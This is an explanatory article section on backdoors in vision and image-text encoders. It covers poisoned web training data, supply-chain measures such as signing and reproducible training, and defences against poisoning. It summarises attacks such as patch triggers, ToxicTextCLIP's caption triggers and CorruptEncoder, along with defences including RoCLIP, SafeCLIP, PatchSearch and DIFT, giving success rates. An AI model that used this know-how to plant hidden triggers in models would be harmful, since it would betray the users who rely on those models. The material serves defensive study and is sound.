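The agencies say that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but they don't name a model that acquired a backdoor this way. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers both malicious content on web pages that developers will later crawl and tampering with finished models. The table compares how the measures work against the three attackers. An intruder or employee who alters the model before release counts as a dishonest provider.

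| Measure | Outsider who poisons web data | Dishonest provider | Third party who republishes an altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum from the provider's own site | No protection | No protection | Reveals the change |
| Provider's signature | No protection | No protection, but links the provider to the file | Reveals the change, if the user checks who signed |
| Safe file format | No protection | Blocks hidden code but not a backdoor | Blocks hidden code but not a backdoor |
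| Hub's malware scan | No protection | Finds some hidden code but not a backdoor | Finds some hidden code but not a backdoor |
| Record of training data | Helps to trace affected models once someone finds the poison | Little, because the provider can lie | Little, because the attacker can copy the record |
| Official download from a reputable provider | Depends on how the provider selects data and trains | Makes an attack less likely | Avoids the altered copy |

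The measures in the table are most effective against the third party. A user who downloads a verified official copy of CLIP or DINOv2 avoids BadEncoder, DRUPE and similar attacks by anyone outside the company. But no measure makes that copy safe if the company itself trained on poisoned data, because the company would sign the model without knowing about the backdoor, and the signature would be valid.

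### Does this just mean trusting big companies?

Users can easily take "use a trusted provider" to mean "use a large company". Far more people have heard of Meta than of the consortium behind DeepFaune, and fewer still have heard of Fergus. The advice may therefore steer users towards a few firms whose honesty they can't check. Hubs could also become more concentrated. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, although Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would remain open to every model builder.

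The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that open weights are central to letting users understand and secure what they run. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, but they help less with backdoors than open code does with ordinary software flaws, because nobody can find a trigger simply by reading the weights.

A provider's reputation is some evidence that its models are safe, because a large company has more to lose from a scandal and can afford people to protect its servers. But it is also a more attractive target, and it may train on the largest web crawls. Its name on a model also doesn't guarantee that it trained the model from scratch. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* (2026) notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from weights made by Alibaba, which NVIDIA's public documentation acknowledges. *Think You’ve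 Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026), which covers the same research, reports that country-of-origin labels can hide such dependencies. Trusting a model therefore means trusting every provider that contributed to its weights.

Signing, at least, doesn't favour large firms much. Fergus could sign the British wildlife model with free software. Conservation groups that know his work could verify the signature, and they would trust the model because they know him.

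Reproducible training goes further by giving users evidence, so they need to trust the provider less. The provider publishes the data, code and settings, and someone else repeats the training and compares the result with the released model. The eight agencies recommend a version of this in which the user builds the model from its published components and verifies it with a checksum.

How practical it is to reproduce training depends on the model. Almost anyone with the photographs could repeat Fergus's short fine-tuning run, but few could afford to repeat DINOv3's training, and Meta would first have to share the images. Reproducible training therefore suits small providers who fine-tune existing models, who are also the providers that a reputation-based rule disadvantages most.

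An exact match may be impossible even when everyone is honest. Chips round numbers differently, and small differences build up over a long training run, so the two sets of weights will probably differ slightly and have different checksums. The person checking would have to decide how much difference to accept, which is difficult because the TrojanMaxxing agents needed to change only 0.0003% of the weights.

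The random numbers used in training are another weak point. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a simple model by manipulating only these numbers. A careful training recipe would take them from a source the provider can't influence.

Attested training would let others verify how a model was trained without repeating the training. A processor with a built-in secret key would sign a statement that a certain program, run on data with a certain hash, produced these weights. Others could check the statement in seconds, and the provider wouldn't have to publish the data. However, the user would have to trust the chip maker, which is likely to be another very large company. For models as large as DINOv3, attested training seems to be more of a proposal than an established practice.

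Repeating the training or checking an attestation of it could expose a provider who secretly altered the weights afterwards, but neither removes poison from the training data. If an outsider has planted 300 captioned photographs in a web crawl, repeating the training faithfully will probably produce the same backdoor, and an attestation will correctly certify the backdoored model. If the provider published the data, other people could look for the photographs. Otherwise, the user depends on how well the provider's pre-training resists the poison.

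## How can CLIP be pre-trained safely on poisoned data?

A company that trains CLIP on web data can try to remove the poisoned pairs beforehand, or change the training so that any pairs it misses do little harm. Repairing the model afterwards is harder. CleanCLIP, for instance, needs clean pairs, which the company may not have. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) applied CleanCLIP's loss to poisoned data instead of clean pairs in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, and a patch backdoor succeeded 49% of the time, the same as with no defence.

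### Why filtering is hard

Suppose a dataset has 3 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, and a filter catches every poisoned pair but also rejects 1% of the clean ones, or about 30,000. Losing 1% of the data would hardly hurt the model, but only about one in a hundred rejected pairs is poisoned, so it is hard to tell from the rejected pairs whether anyone attacked the dataset. With 400 million pairs, the same filter would reject about 4 million clean ones.

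Actual filters can do much worse than this. An obvious one measures how similar each image's embedding is to its caption's and discards the worst matches. That takes a trained model, and a provider without a trusted one has to train it on the suspect data. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions with targeted poisons. They trained CLIP for one pass through the data, then used their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to set the similarity threshold. A real provider wouldn't have that knowledge.

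| Share of data poisoned | Clean pairs lost to remove 75% of poisons | Clean pairs lost to remove 95% of poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

At the two highest rates, the filter did worse than discarding pairs at random, which would remove 75% of the poisons along with 75% of the clean pairs. After a single pass, the model had evidently learned to treat the poisoned images and captions as good matches. Even at the lowest rate, removing 75% or 85% of the poisons and retraining left the attack working more than half the time.

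A trusted model doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues, who developed the CASCADE detector, found that the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. This is probably partly because many clean web captions describe their pictures only loosely.

### RoCLIP

Yang and colleagues' own defence, RoCLIP, keeps the poisoned pairs in the dataset but regularly gives the images different captions.

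1. The training code keeps a pool of caption embeddings, about 2% as many as there are pairs in the dataset. The pool starts with random captions, and each new batch replaces the oldest ones.
2. In every third pass through the data, the code finds the caption in the pool that is closest to each image and trains on that instead of the image's own caption.
3. In the other passes, it trains on the original pairs.
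4. Throughout, it crops, recolours and blurs the images, and swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.

For image embedding u_i and pool P, the replacement caption is

$$v_{n(i)} = \arg\min_{p \in P} \lVert u_i - p \rVert$$

and the code puts it in place of v_i in CLIP's usual loss.

A poisoned pair might match a photograph of a dog with the trigger patch to a caption about basketball. Early in training, the model is already placing many ordinary dog pictures closer to dog captions, while only the few poisoned pairs link the patch to basketball. The closest caption in the pool is therefore more likely to be about a dog. Yang and colleagues checked this with a photograph of a deer that they had paired with 15 captions about trucks. RoCLIP mostly matched it with captions that weren't about trucks, while most clean images got captions from the right category.

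RoCLIP was tested by training a ResNet-50 CLIP on a million image-caption pairs, 150 of which had a patch trigger. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 78% to zero. The success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 93.75% to 12.5%, or from 15 of 16 photographs to two. Each pass through the data took about 6% longer than with plain CLIP. When the attacker poisoned up to 1% of the data, using the pool in every second pass kept the success rate of targeted poisoning at 12.5% or below, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 21%.

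Yang and colleagues report that RoCLIP raises linear-probe accuracy by up to ten points. Their smaller experiment, on 100,000 pairs, suggests that the gain comes from the altered images and captions, not the pool.

| Training | Backdoor success | Targeted success | CIFAR-10 accuracy, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Alterations only | 0.3% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0.7% | 0% | 60.1% |
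| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The alterations alone nearly eliminated the patch backdoor and gave the best accuracy. The pool mainly helped against targeted poisoning, and adding it to the alterations lowered accuracy by almost six points.

### SafeCLIP

RoCLIP sometimes replaces a good caption with a worse one. SafeCLIP, a later method from the same team, keeps the original captions but delays using suspect ones. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) describes the method's four stages.

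During a warm-up of five passes over the data, the image encoder learns only from images and the text encoder only from captions, with contrastive losses similar to SimCLR's. This groups dog pictures with other dog pictures and basketball captions with other basketball captions, but does not yet link pictures to their captions. To stop images from being grouped by a shared trigger, the code matches each image with a similar one from a pool as well as with another view of itself.

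The code then trains on all the picture-caption pairs once with the CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This is enough to bring large groups of matching pictures and captions closer together, but the poisoned pairs remain far apart.

**Sorting.** The code measures the similarity s_i of each pair and models all the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one high and one low. The probability that a pair belongs to the high curve is

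$$p_i = \frac{\phi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s_i \mid \mu_h, \sigma_h^2)}{\phi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s_i \mid \mu_h, \sigma_h^2) + \phi_l\,\mathcal{N}(s_i \mid \mu_l, \sigma_l^2)}$$

where μ and σ are each curve's centre and width, and φ is its share of the data. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set.

**Main training.** The model learns from safe pairs with the CLIP loss. It still uses the risky pairs, but only as separate images and captions:

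$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}(\text{risky})$$

After each pass, the code scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data. Rescoring can remove a poisoned pair that entered the set earlier.

One slow pass worked better than none or two, with only 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ending up in the safe set. Without a slow pass, 12% ended up there because the model couldn't yet tell which captions matched which pictures. After two, the figure was 6.8% because the model had begun to learn the poisoned pairs.

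Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on the full Conceptual Captions dataset, with 0.05% of the data poisoned for the patch and targeted attacks and 0.15% for three subtler backdoors. The attacks succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time against plain CLIP and at most 0.3% of the time against SafeCLIP. On two smaller datasets, COCO and Visual Genome, the attack using a faint overlay still succeeded against SafeCLIP 2% and 5% of the time.

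RoCLIP did about as well as SafeCLIP against the attacks on Conceptual Captions, but its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only 5.8%, compared with 18.2% for SafeCLIP and 19.4% for plain CLIP. Part of this gap may come from shorter training. Yang and colleagues trained RoCLIP for 24 passes and the other models for 48, because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison. They estimate that SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the total training time.

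SafeCLIP can fail when too much of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the warm-up no longer separated most poisoned pairs from clean ones, although a patch attack on COCO at that rate still failed.

Training on risky images separately could also make the model vulnerable to image-only attacks that put a trigger on correctly captioned pictures of the target class. Yang and colleagues tried such an attack, poisoning up to 0.15% of the data. Most of the triggered images went into the risky set, but the backdoor never worked with a linear probe. This is only moderately reassuring, since most successful image-only attacks poisoned at least 0.5% of the data.

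### Finding poisoned pairs by their isolation

Huang and colleagues also filter the data, but use a different score. They first train an ordinary CLIP model on the suspect data so that it learns the backdoor. The trigger dominates the embeddings of the poisoned images and separates them from those of clean images. In a small random batch, a poisoned image therefore has no close neighbours.

To measure this, they take batches of 2,048 pairs and find the distance from each image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually set to 16. They compare that distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

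$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here q is the image's embedding, N_k(q) is its k nearest neighbours, and d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.8 away and its neighbours' 16th neighbours are 0.4 away, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

The small batches matter because, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image is the only poisoned one in its batch about four times out of five. If the code searched the whole dataset, the image would have a couple of hundred other poisoned images close by and might look ordinary. The same problem arises within batches when poisoning is heavy. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method ranked a poisoned pair above a clean one only 63% of the time, but raising k to 256 brought this back to almost 100%.

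With a ResNet-50 trained on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs still online, a poisoned pair outranked a clean one in more than 97% of comparisons for every attack. Catching 95% of the patch poisons, roughly 220 of 230, meant rejecting 0.25% of clean pairs, or about 5,800. For triggers on images whose captions already mentioned the target, the share of clean pairs rejected rose to 11%. Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer, so Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the provider wants.

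The provider has to train the model that produces the embeddings, score the dataset, and then train again on the cleaned data. Training the first model took about 100 processor-hours, and scoring took 15 minutes on four processors.

Huang and colleagues also ran the method on the original Conceptual Captions data. By looking at the highest-scoring images, they found the 798 birthday-cake pictures that act as an accidental backdoor. They also found placeholder pictures with the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs. Web data evidently contains many unhelpful pairs, which may be why discarding the most isolated 10% lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

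### Retests of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Huang and colleagues compared their filter with both defences on the same data. They used the filter to remove 10% of the pairs, then retrained an ordinary CLIP on the rest. The table gives zero-shot attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Plain CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Retrained after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
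| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Slight warping | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 |
| One chosen photograph | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

SafeCLIP performed far worse in these tests than in its own team's, even though the poisoning rates were at most 0.1%. The last row exaggerates the difference because it depends on a single photograph, so the rate could only be 0% or 100%. The overlay result is stronger evidence that SafeCLIP performed worse. Huang and colleagues used different training settings, and SafeCLIP may be sensitive to such changes because it relies on a warm-up that stops before the model learns the poisons.

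Adding self-supervised losses to the retraining worked even better. It cut the success rate of every attack in the table to 0.3% or less and raised ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point. A provider can therefore combine filtering with safer training.

SafeCLIP did better in another retest, reported by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*. With 0.5% of a million pairs poisoned, attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time against SafeCLIP and between 5% and 56% of the time against RoCLIP. Both retests came from teams with a competing method, and their results conflict on which older defence is stronger.

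### Attacks through the captions

Unlike the attacks above, which put the trigger in the image, *ToxicTextCLIP* puts it in the caption. The aim is to make image search return pictures of boats for any query containing the trigger. In one version, the trigger is the rare word "zx", and in another it is the sentence "Please return high-quality results."

The attacker takes pictures of boats and gives them captions about other things, with the trigger added at the end. To select captions, the method removes a few words at a time to separate the part that names the subject from the part that describes the setting, then ranks the captions by how well the setting fits the required class. A text generator that also takes the picture as input writes more captions in the same style. These score better than the original web captions on a standard measure of fluency.

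The researchers trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The word backdoor used 20 boat pictures with five captions each, or 0.01% of the data. For the two backdoors, the table gives Hit@1, which measures how often the search puts a target picture first. Hit@1 was 0.4% without an attack. The table also gives the ordinary success rate for a targeted attack on single photographs.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
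|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger sentence (Hit@1) | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Trigger word (Hit@1) | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% |
| Single photographs (success rate) | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |

On a million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, the trigger sentence reached 73% under RoCLIP and 42% under SafeCLIP.

RoCLIP's protection against image triggers comes largely from cropping and recolouring images, which can cut off or change a patch but don't affect captions. RoCLIP also deletes and replaces words in captions, which can remove the trigger word "zx" but usually leaves most of a trigger sentence intact. This is probably why the sentence trigger survived so much better than the word trigger.

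SafeCLIP looks for captions that don't match their images. A caption with a plausible setting is less obviously wrong, so more poisoned pairs are likely to enter the safe set. Plain captions chosen at random and given the same trigger sentence reached only 20% under SafeCLIP, so choosing the text carefully helped the attacker.

The test may still understate what SafeCLIP can do, because it used 10 training passes and the original SafeCLIP experiments used 48. The word and sentence backdoors work only if their trigger passes through the text encoder, so they don't threaten someone who uses only CLIP's image encoder, although the targeted attack on photographs still does.

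Huang and colleagues' filter could well miss these text triggers too, because it scores the image's embedding, and an ordinary picture of a boat should have plenty of neighbours.

### Newer methods

Zhang and colleagues' method, **OTCCLIP**, works like RoCLIP but chooses the replacement captions more carefully. RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP compares image patches with individual words and calculates the cheapest way to assign one to the other:

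$$\min_T \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv})$$

S_uv is the similarity between patch u and word v, and T_uv is how much of the patch the method assigns to that word. Every patch has to go somewhere, so a small trigger in the corner of a dog picture can't easily outweigh the patches that show the dog. (The full formula has an extra term that speeds up the calculation.)

With 0.5% of a million pairs poisoned, OTCCLIP cut the success rates of all five attacks to 0.3% or less. Its average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 13.1%, compared with 10.4% for plain CLIP. One pass took just over two hours with OTCCLIP, 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP and more than four hours with SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP's overhead was much higher than its own team reported, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its large risky set. SafeCLIP trains on that set in both original and altered form.

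Chen and colleagues' **CASCADE** filters the data in two stages. It first uses part of an image-captioning model to predict what the caption's embedding should be, and calculates

$$\Delta = \big|\cos(u, \hat{v}) - \cos(u, v)\big|$$

where u is the image's embedding, v is the caption's and v̂ is the prediction. A large gap suggests that the caption doesn't belong to the picture. CASCADE accepts the pairs with clearly small gaps and treats those with the largest gaps as known poisons. It then checks whether the captions of the remaining pairs resemble the captions of these known poisons, since an attacker's captions usually concern one target.

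On Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the data poisoned, CASCADE had to reject an average of 5.8% of clean pairs across nine attacks to catch every poison. Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of poisons that the second stage misses, but the proof assumes that the hard-to-spot poisons resemble the obvious ones, which an attacker has an incentive to violate. If the dataset contains no poisons, CASCADE will still select some clean pairs whose captions don't match their images as its "known poisons".

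*TraceGuard* needs no model trained on the suspect data. It uses public image and text encoders to look for the traces that a group of poisons leaves across the dataset. One of its six measures is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

where N(i) contains the k images most similar to image i, and t is a caption's embedding. A dog picture with a basketball caption scores low, because similar pictures have captions about dogs. Other measures count repeated phrases and test whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by several combinations of these measures and looks for pairs near the top of more than one ranking. It also decides how much to remove, so the provider doesn't need to guess the poisoning rate.

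Over 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean pairs. In the example of 300 poisons among 3 million pairs, those rates would leave about five poisons and discard 162,000 clean pairs. After retraining, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of 1% or less. Some attacks designed with TraceGuard in mind still got past it, and it also removed data from datasets that contained no poisons. Counting repeated phrases might help against a trigger sentence like the one in the ToxicTextCLIP experiments.

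### How large the tests were

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, far more than the tests of these defences used. OTCCLIP was tested on up to a million pairs, and RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CASCADE on up to about 3 million. Huang and colleagues also tested their detector on Conceptual 12M, which has about 12 million pairs, and it ranked patch-poisoned pairs as more suspicious than clean ones 99.5% of the time.

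The models in these tests were also weak. Those trained on Conceptual Captions scored below 20% on ImageNet without labelled examples, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 76.2%. A defence that doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model scoring 17% might still reduce that of a model scoring 76%. RoCLIP and OTCCLIP, for example, replace an image's caption with a similar one, which discards details that a stronger model could have learned from.

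The main obstacle to using Huang and colleagues' method at full scale is having to train twice. A provider could save money by using a small model to clean the data for a large one. But the method works only if the small model has learned the trigger, and Carlini and Terzis found that their smallest models never did. Poisons that the small model fails to learn may not look isolated, so they could stay in the data and the large model could still learn them.

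## How can image-only pre-training resist poisoned data?

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and most filters for CLIP data rely on the mismatch between poisoned images and their captions. A provider who trains on images alone has no captions to compare, and a poisoned image may be an ordinary photograph of a Rottweiler with a small square added as the trigger. The provider can instead look for the trigger in the data, or change the training so that the encoder is less likely to learn it.

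### Why defences for labelled data carry over badly

Many defences exist for classifiers trained on labelled images. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* tests several of them on encoders. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data for both classifiers and encoders, using similar triggers, then compared how each learned the backdoor.

A classifier learns a trigger much faster than it learns what dogs or trucks look like, so its loss on poisoned images drops almost at once. A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this early drop to find the poisoned images. When it picked out 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in a classifier's data but only 2.4% of those in an image-only encoder's data, because the encoder's loss had fallen at much the same pace on poisoned and clean images. Picking at random would have caught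 1%.

A classifier also grouped the poisoned images apart from clean images of the target class in its embeddings, whereas an encoder mixed the two. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target-class image were poisoned, roughly as many as were clean images of that class. This mixing defeats defences that look for a separate group of poisoned images. It also hampers pruning, which removes units that clean images rarely activate. Removing about 240 units eliminated the backdoor from a classifier, but pruning the encoder lowered accuracy along with attack success.

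This is probably because a classifier can learn to link the trigger to the target class from the label alone, ignoring the dog in a poisoned picture. An encoder trains without labels, so it can link the trigger to other dogs only by learning the trigger and the dog from the same picture. If this is right, a trigger that overwhelms the dog should weaken the attack. That happened in a patch attack on BYOL using CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The attack succeeded 35% of the time with a 5-pixel patch and 66% with a 10-pixel patch, but only 2% with a 15-pixel patch. Making the patch larger didn't weaken the attack on classifiers.

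Some of the failures have less to do with how the model was trained. Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when its anomaly index is above 2, gave 4.57 for a classifier with a patch backdoor and 1.09 for an encoder with one. When the trigger was a colour ripple like CTRL's, it gave 1.47 and 0.72, so it missed the backdoor in both models.

### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use the backdoor to find the poison. A trigger patch covers about 5% of the picture but largely determines its embedding, so pasting it onto other pictures should move their embeddings too. Their method, PatchSearch, needs neither labels nor trusted data:

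1. Train an encoder on the suspect data, and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings.
2. For a given image, use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture a model relies on, to find the region that best explains its cluster. Cut out a 60 × 60 pixel square there.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 test images and count how many move to the cluster of the image it came from.
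4. Score two random images per cluster, discard the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none are left.
5. Take the 20 highest-scoring squares and train a small classifier to recognise pictures that contain them.
6. Remove every image that this classifier flags, and pre-train again on the rest.

The score in step 3 is

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \sum_{x \in F} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x) \neq c(x_i)\ \text{and}\ c(x \oplus t_i) = c(x_i)\big]$$

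where F is the set of test images, t_i is the square cut from image x_i, and c gives an image's cluster. A trigger might move hundreds of the 1,000 images, while a square of grass would move few.

Because of step 4, PatchSearch scores only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. The small classifier then checks all 127,000. With 0.5% of the data poisoned and a ViT-B encoder trained with MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for transformers, PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisons, and 48.3% of the images it removed were poisoned. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. On an unpoisoned dataset, PatchSearch removed about 5% of the images and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

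The user doesn't know the trigger's size, and the method works poorly if the square is much too large or too small. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. In their tests, this rule picked the best size each time.

The encoder used for the search also has to learn the backdoor well. A ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 learned it too weakly for PatchSearch to find the poisons, so Tejankar and colleagues used the ViT-B encoder to clean the data before training the ResNet-18 on it. A provider who uses a small search model to save money may have the same problem.

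### Cluster activation masking

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, argue that Grad-CAM often points to the wrong part of the picture. Their method, PoisonCAM, keeps most of PatchSearch but finds the suspicious square by covering things up. It blanks out 256 random squares of each image, one at a time, and checks whether the image changes cluster. The results form a map

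$$A = \frac{\sum_j a_j\, m_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where m_j marks the pixels covered in trial j. The score a_j is 1 if the image changed cluster, and otherwise a number between 0 and 1 that grows with its distance from the cluster's centre. The square with the highest total on this map is the suspected trigger.

Qian and colleagues expect an image without its trigger to return to the cluster of its true class. But the poisoned images already show the target class, so a poisoned image of a Rottweiler would still show a Rottweiler after the trigger was removed. The method probably works because it uses 1,000 clusters for 100 classes, so Rottweiler images with the trigger square can form their own cluster.

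In their comparison, which also used ViT-B and MoCo v3 on ImageNet-100, PoisonCAM did better than PatchSearch:

| | No defence | PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons found | – | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Share of removed images that were poisoned | – | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| Attack success after retraining | 38.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

Qian and colleagues' figures for PatchSearch are far worse than those of Tejankar and colleagues, who found that 48.3% of the images it removed were poisoned, almost the same as PoisonCAM's 49.3%. Qian and colleagues ran the official PatchSearch code on models they had trained themselves, and it is unclear why their results were worse. PoisonCAM may be more dependable, but its best results are no better than those first reported for PatchSearch.

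Both methods roughly double the compute needed for pre-training, because the provider has to train one encoder to find the poisoned images and another on the cleaned data. The search adds little to this, since PoisonCAM's 256 trials on 8,000 images are equivalent to about 16 passes through ImageNet-100, without any training steps.

Stopping the first training run early could save some computation. With "laptop" as the target, the classifier labelled 2,390 triggered images as laptops after 60 of the 200 passes and 2,593 at the end. With "goose", the number was 566 after 60 passes and 1,758 at the end, so the right stopping point depends on an attack the provider knows nothing about.

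### Triggers spread over the whole picture

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM both assume that the trigger is a patch. Tejankar and colleagues state that PatchSearch is only for patch-based attacks whose triggers are smaller than the main object. If the trigger is a faint ripple across the whole picture, covering one square leaves the rest of the ripple in place, and pasting one square onto another picture transfers only a fraction of it. Even a patch can be hard to find if the attacker arranges the picture differently. Chen and colleagues report that their noisy-alignment attack, which uses composite images, is hard to detect with existing methods, including those made for self-supervised training.

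*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* suggests a filter that doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. Poisoned images lie among clean ones of the target class but cluster more tightly, so the researchers removed the densest clusters and retrained the encoder. Against a ripple trigger on CIFAR-10, one setting caught 96.6% of the poisons, rejected 10.2% of clean images and left a 13.3% attack success rate. A stricter setting rejected only 0.4% of clean images but missed about 100 of the 500 poisons, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time after retraining. A slower clustering program caught 99.6% of the poisons and rejected no clean images, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

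### DIFT

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the same density signal during training, so the provider doesn't have to start again. After each pass through the data, DIFT picks the images whose embeddings have the closest neighbours. Some of these are clean, so it compares them with ten trusted "anchor" images from each class. A clean image should lie near the anchors of some class, so DIFT treats images far from all the anchors as poisoned. It keeps as suspects only the images it selects after every pass. Once the selection settles, it adds other images with similar embeddings, to catch poisoned images at the edges of the group.

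Removing these images doesn't remove what the encoder has already learned from them. DIFT therefore trains the encoder briefly on the poisoned images alone, with a loss that pushes them apart:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert^2$$

Here z_i is the embedding of poisoned image i, and n is the number of such images. The first term falls as the distances between the embeddings grow. The second term, weighted by λ, stops the embeddings from growing without limit. The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable. Normal training then resumes on the remaining data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack worked 86.4% of the time without this step.

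The main tests used CTRL's colour ripple and a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the results on ImageNet-100 in percent.

| Pre-training method | Success, no defence | Density filter and retraining | The same, plus pruning | DIFT | Clean accuracy, no defence → DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 49.1 | 37.1 | 19.2 | 5.3 | 50.2 → 45.9 |
| MoCo | 67.1 | 48.8 | 27.7 | 5.2 | 48.8 → 45.5 |
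| BYOL | 53.8 | 41.6 | 22.3 | 3.6 | 49.0 → 44.6 |

DIFT therefore handles a whole-image trigger much better than the plain density filter, but it lowers accuracy by three to four points. Zhu and colleagues report that it also works against the patch attack and CorruptEncoder.

The anchors require only ten images per class on ImageNet-100, but they would be harder to choose for a web crawl, which has no list of classes. A clean image of something the anchors don't cover could look poisoned. The earlier study found poisoned images mixed with the target class, so it's odd that they should lie far from every class here. Perhaps they form a tight group at the edge of the target class.

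Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that backdoors make embeddings cluster, but it gives this claim little support at realistic poisoning rates. Their bound depends on the square of the poisoning rate, so at 1% the poison changes the relevant term by at most 0.01%. For triggered images, the proof assumes that the attack brings their embeddings closer together.

### Changing the crops

CorruptEncoder works when one crop shows the target object and the other shows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the attack, tried to prevent this with "localized cropping", which keeps the two crops close together. It takes a random crop, enlarges that region by 20%, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The table compares this with other changes to MoCo v2, using a classifier for 100 ImageNet classes that were not in the pre-training data.

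| Training | Clean accuracy without an attack | CorruptEncoder success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.8% | 89.9% |
| Localized cropping | 56.2% | 0.9% |
| Crops chosen to contain the main object | 61.3% | 90.8% |
| Random cropping only, no recolouring or blurring | 44.2% | 69.3% |
| No random cropping | 32.4% | 2.0% |

Localized cropping stops the attack but lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, because the encoder learns to recognise objects in large part by matching distant parts of a picture. Removing cropping altogether lowers accuracy by 28 points.

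Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against two versions of their own attack. It may do nothing against the plain patch attack, which seems to depend on both crops containing the trigger. Taking the crops close together would make this more common, so localized cropping could even help the attacker.

### Mixing pictures

A training change called i-CutMix appears to both improve accuracy and give some protection. It pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another, then trains the encoder to treat the result as a mix of the two, in proportion to the area each occupies. Tejankar and colleagues tested it alone and with PatchSearch. Each cell gives attack success followed by clean accuracy, in percent.

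| Encoder and poisoning rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5 / 70.6 | 4.9 / 75.6 | 0.8 / 70.2 | 0.4 / 75.2 |
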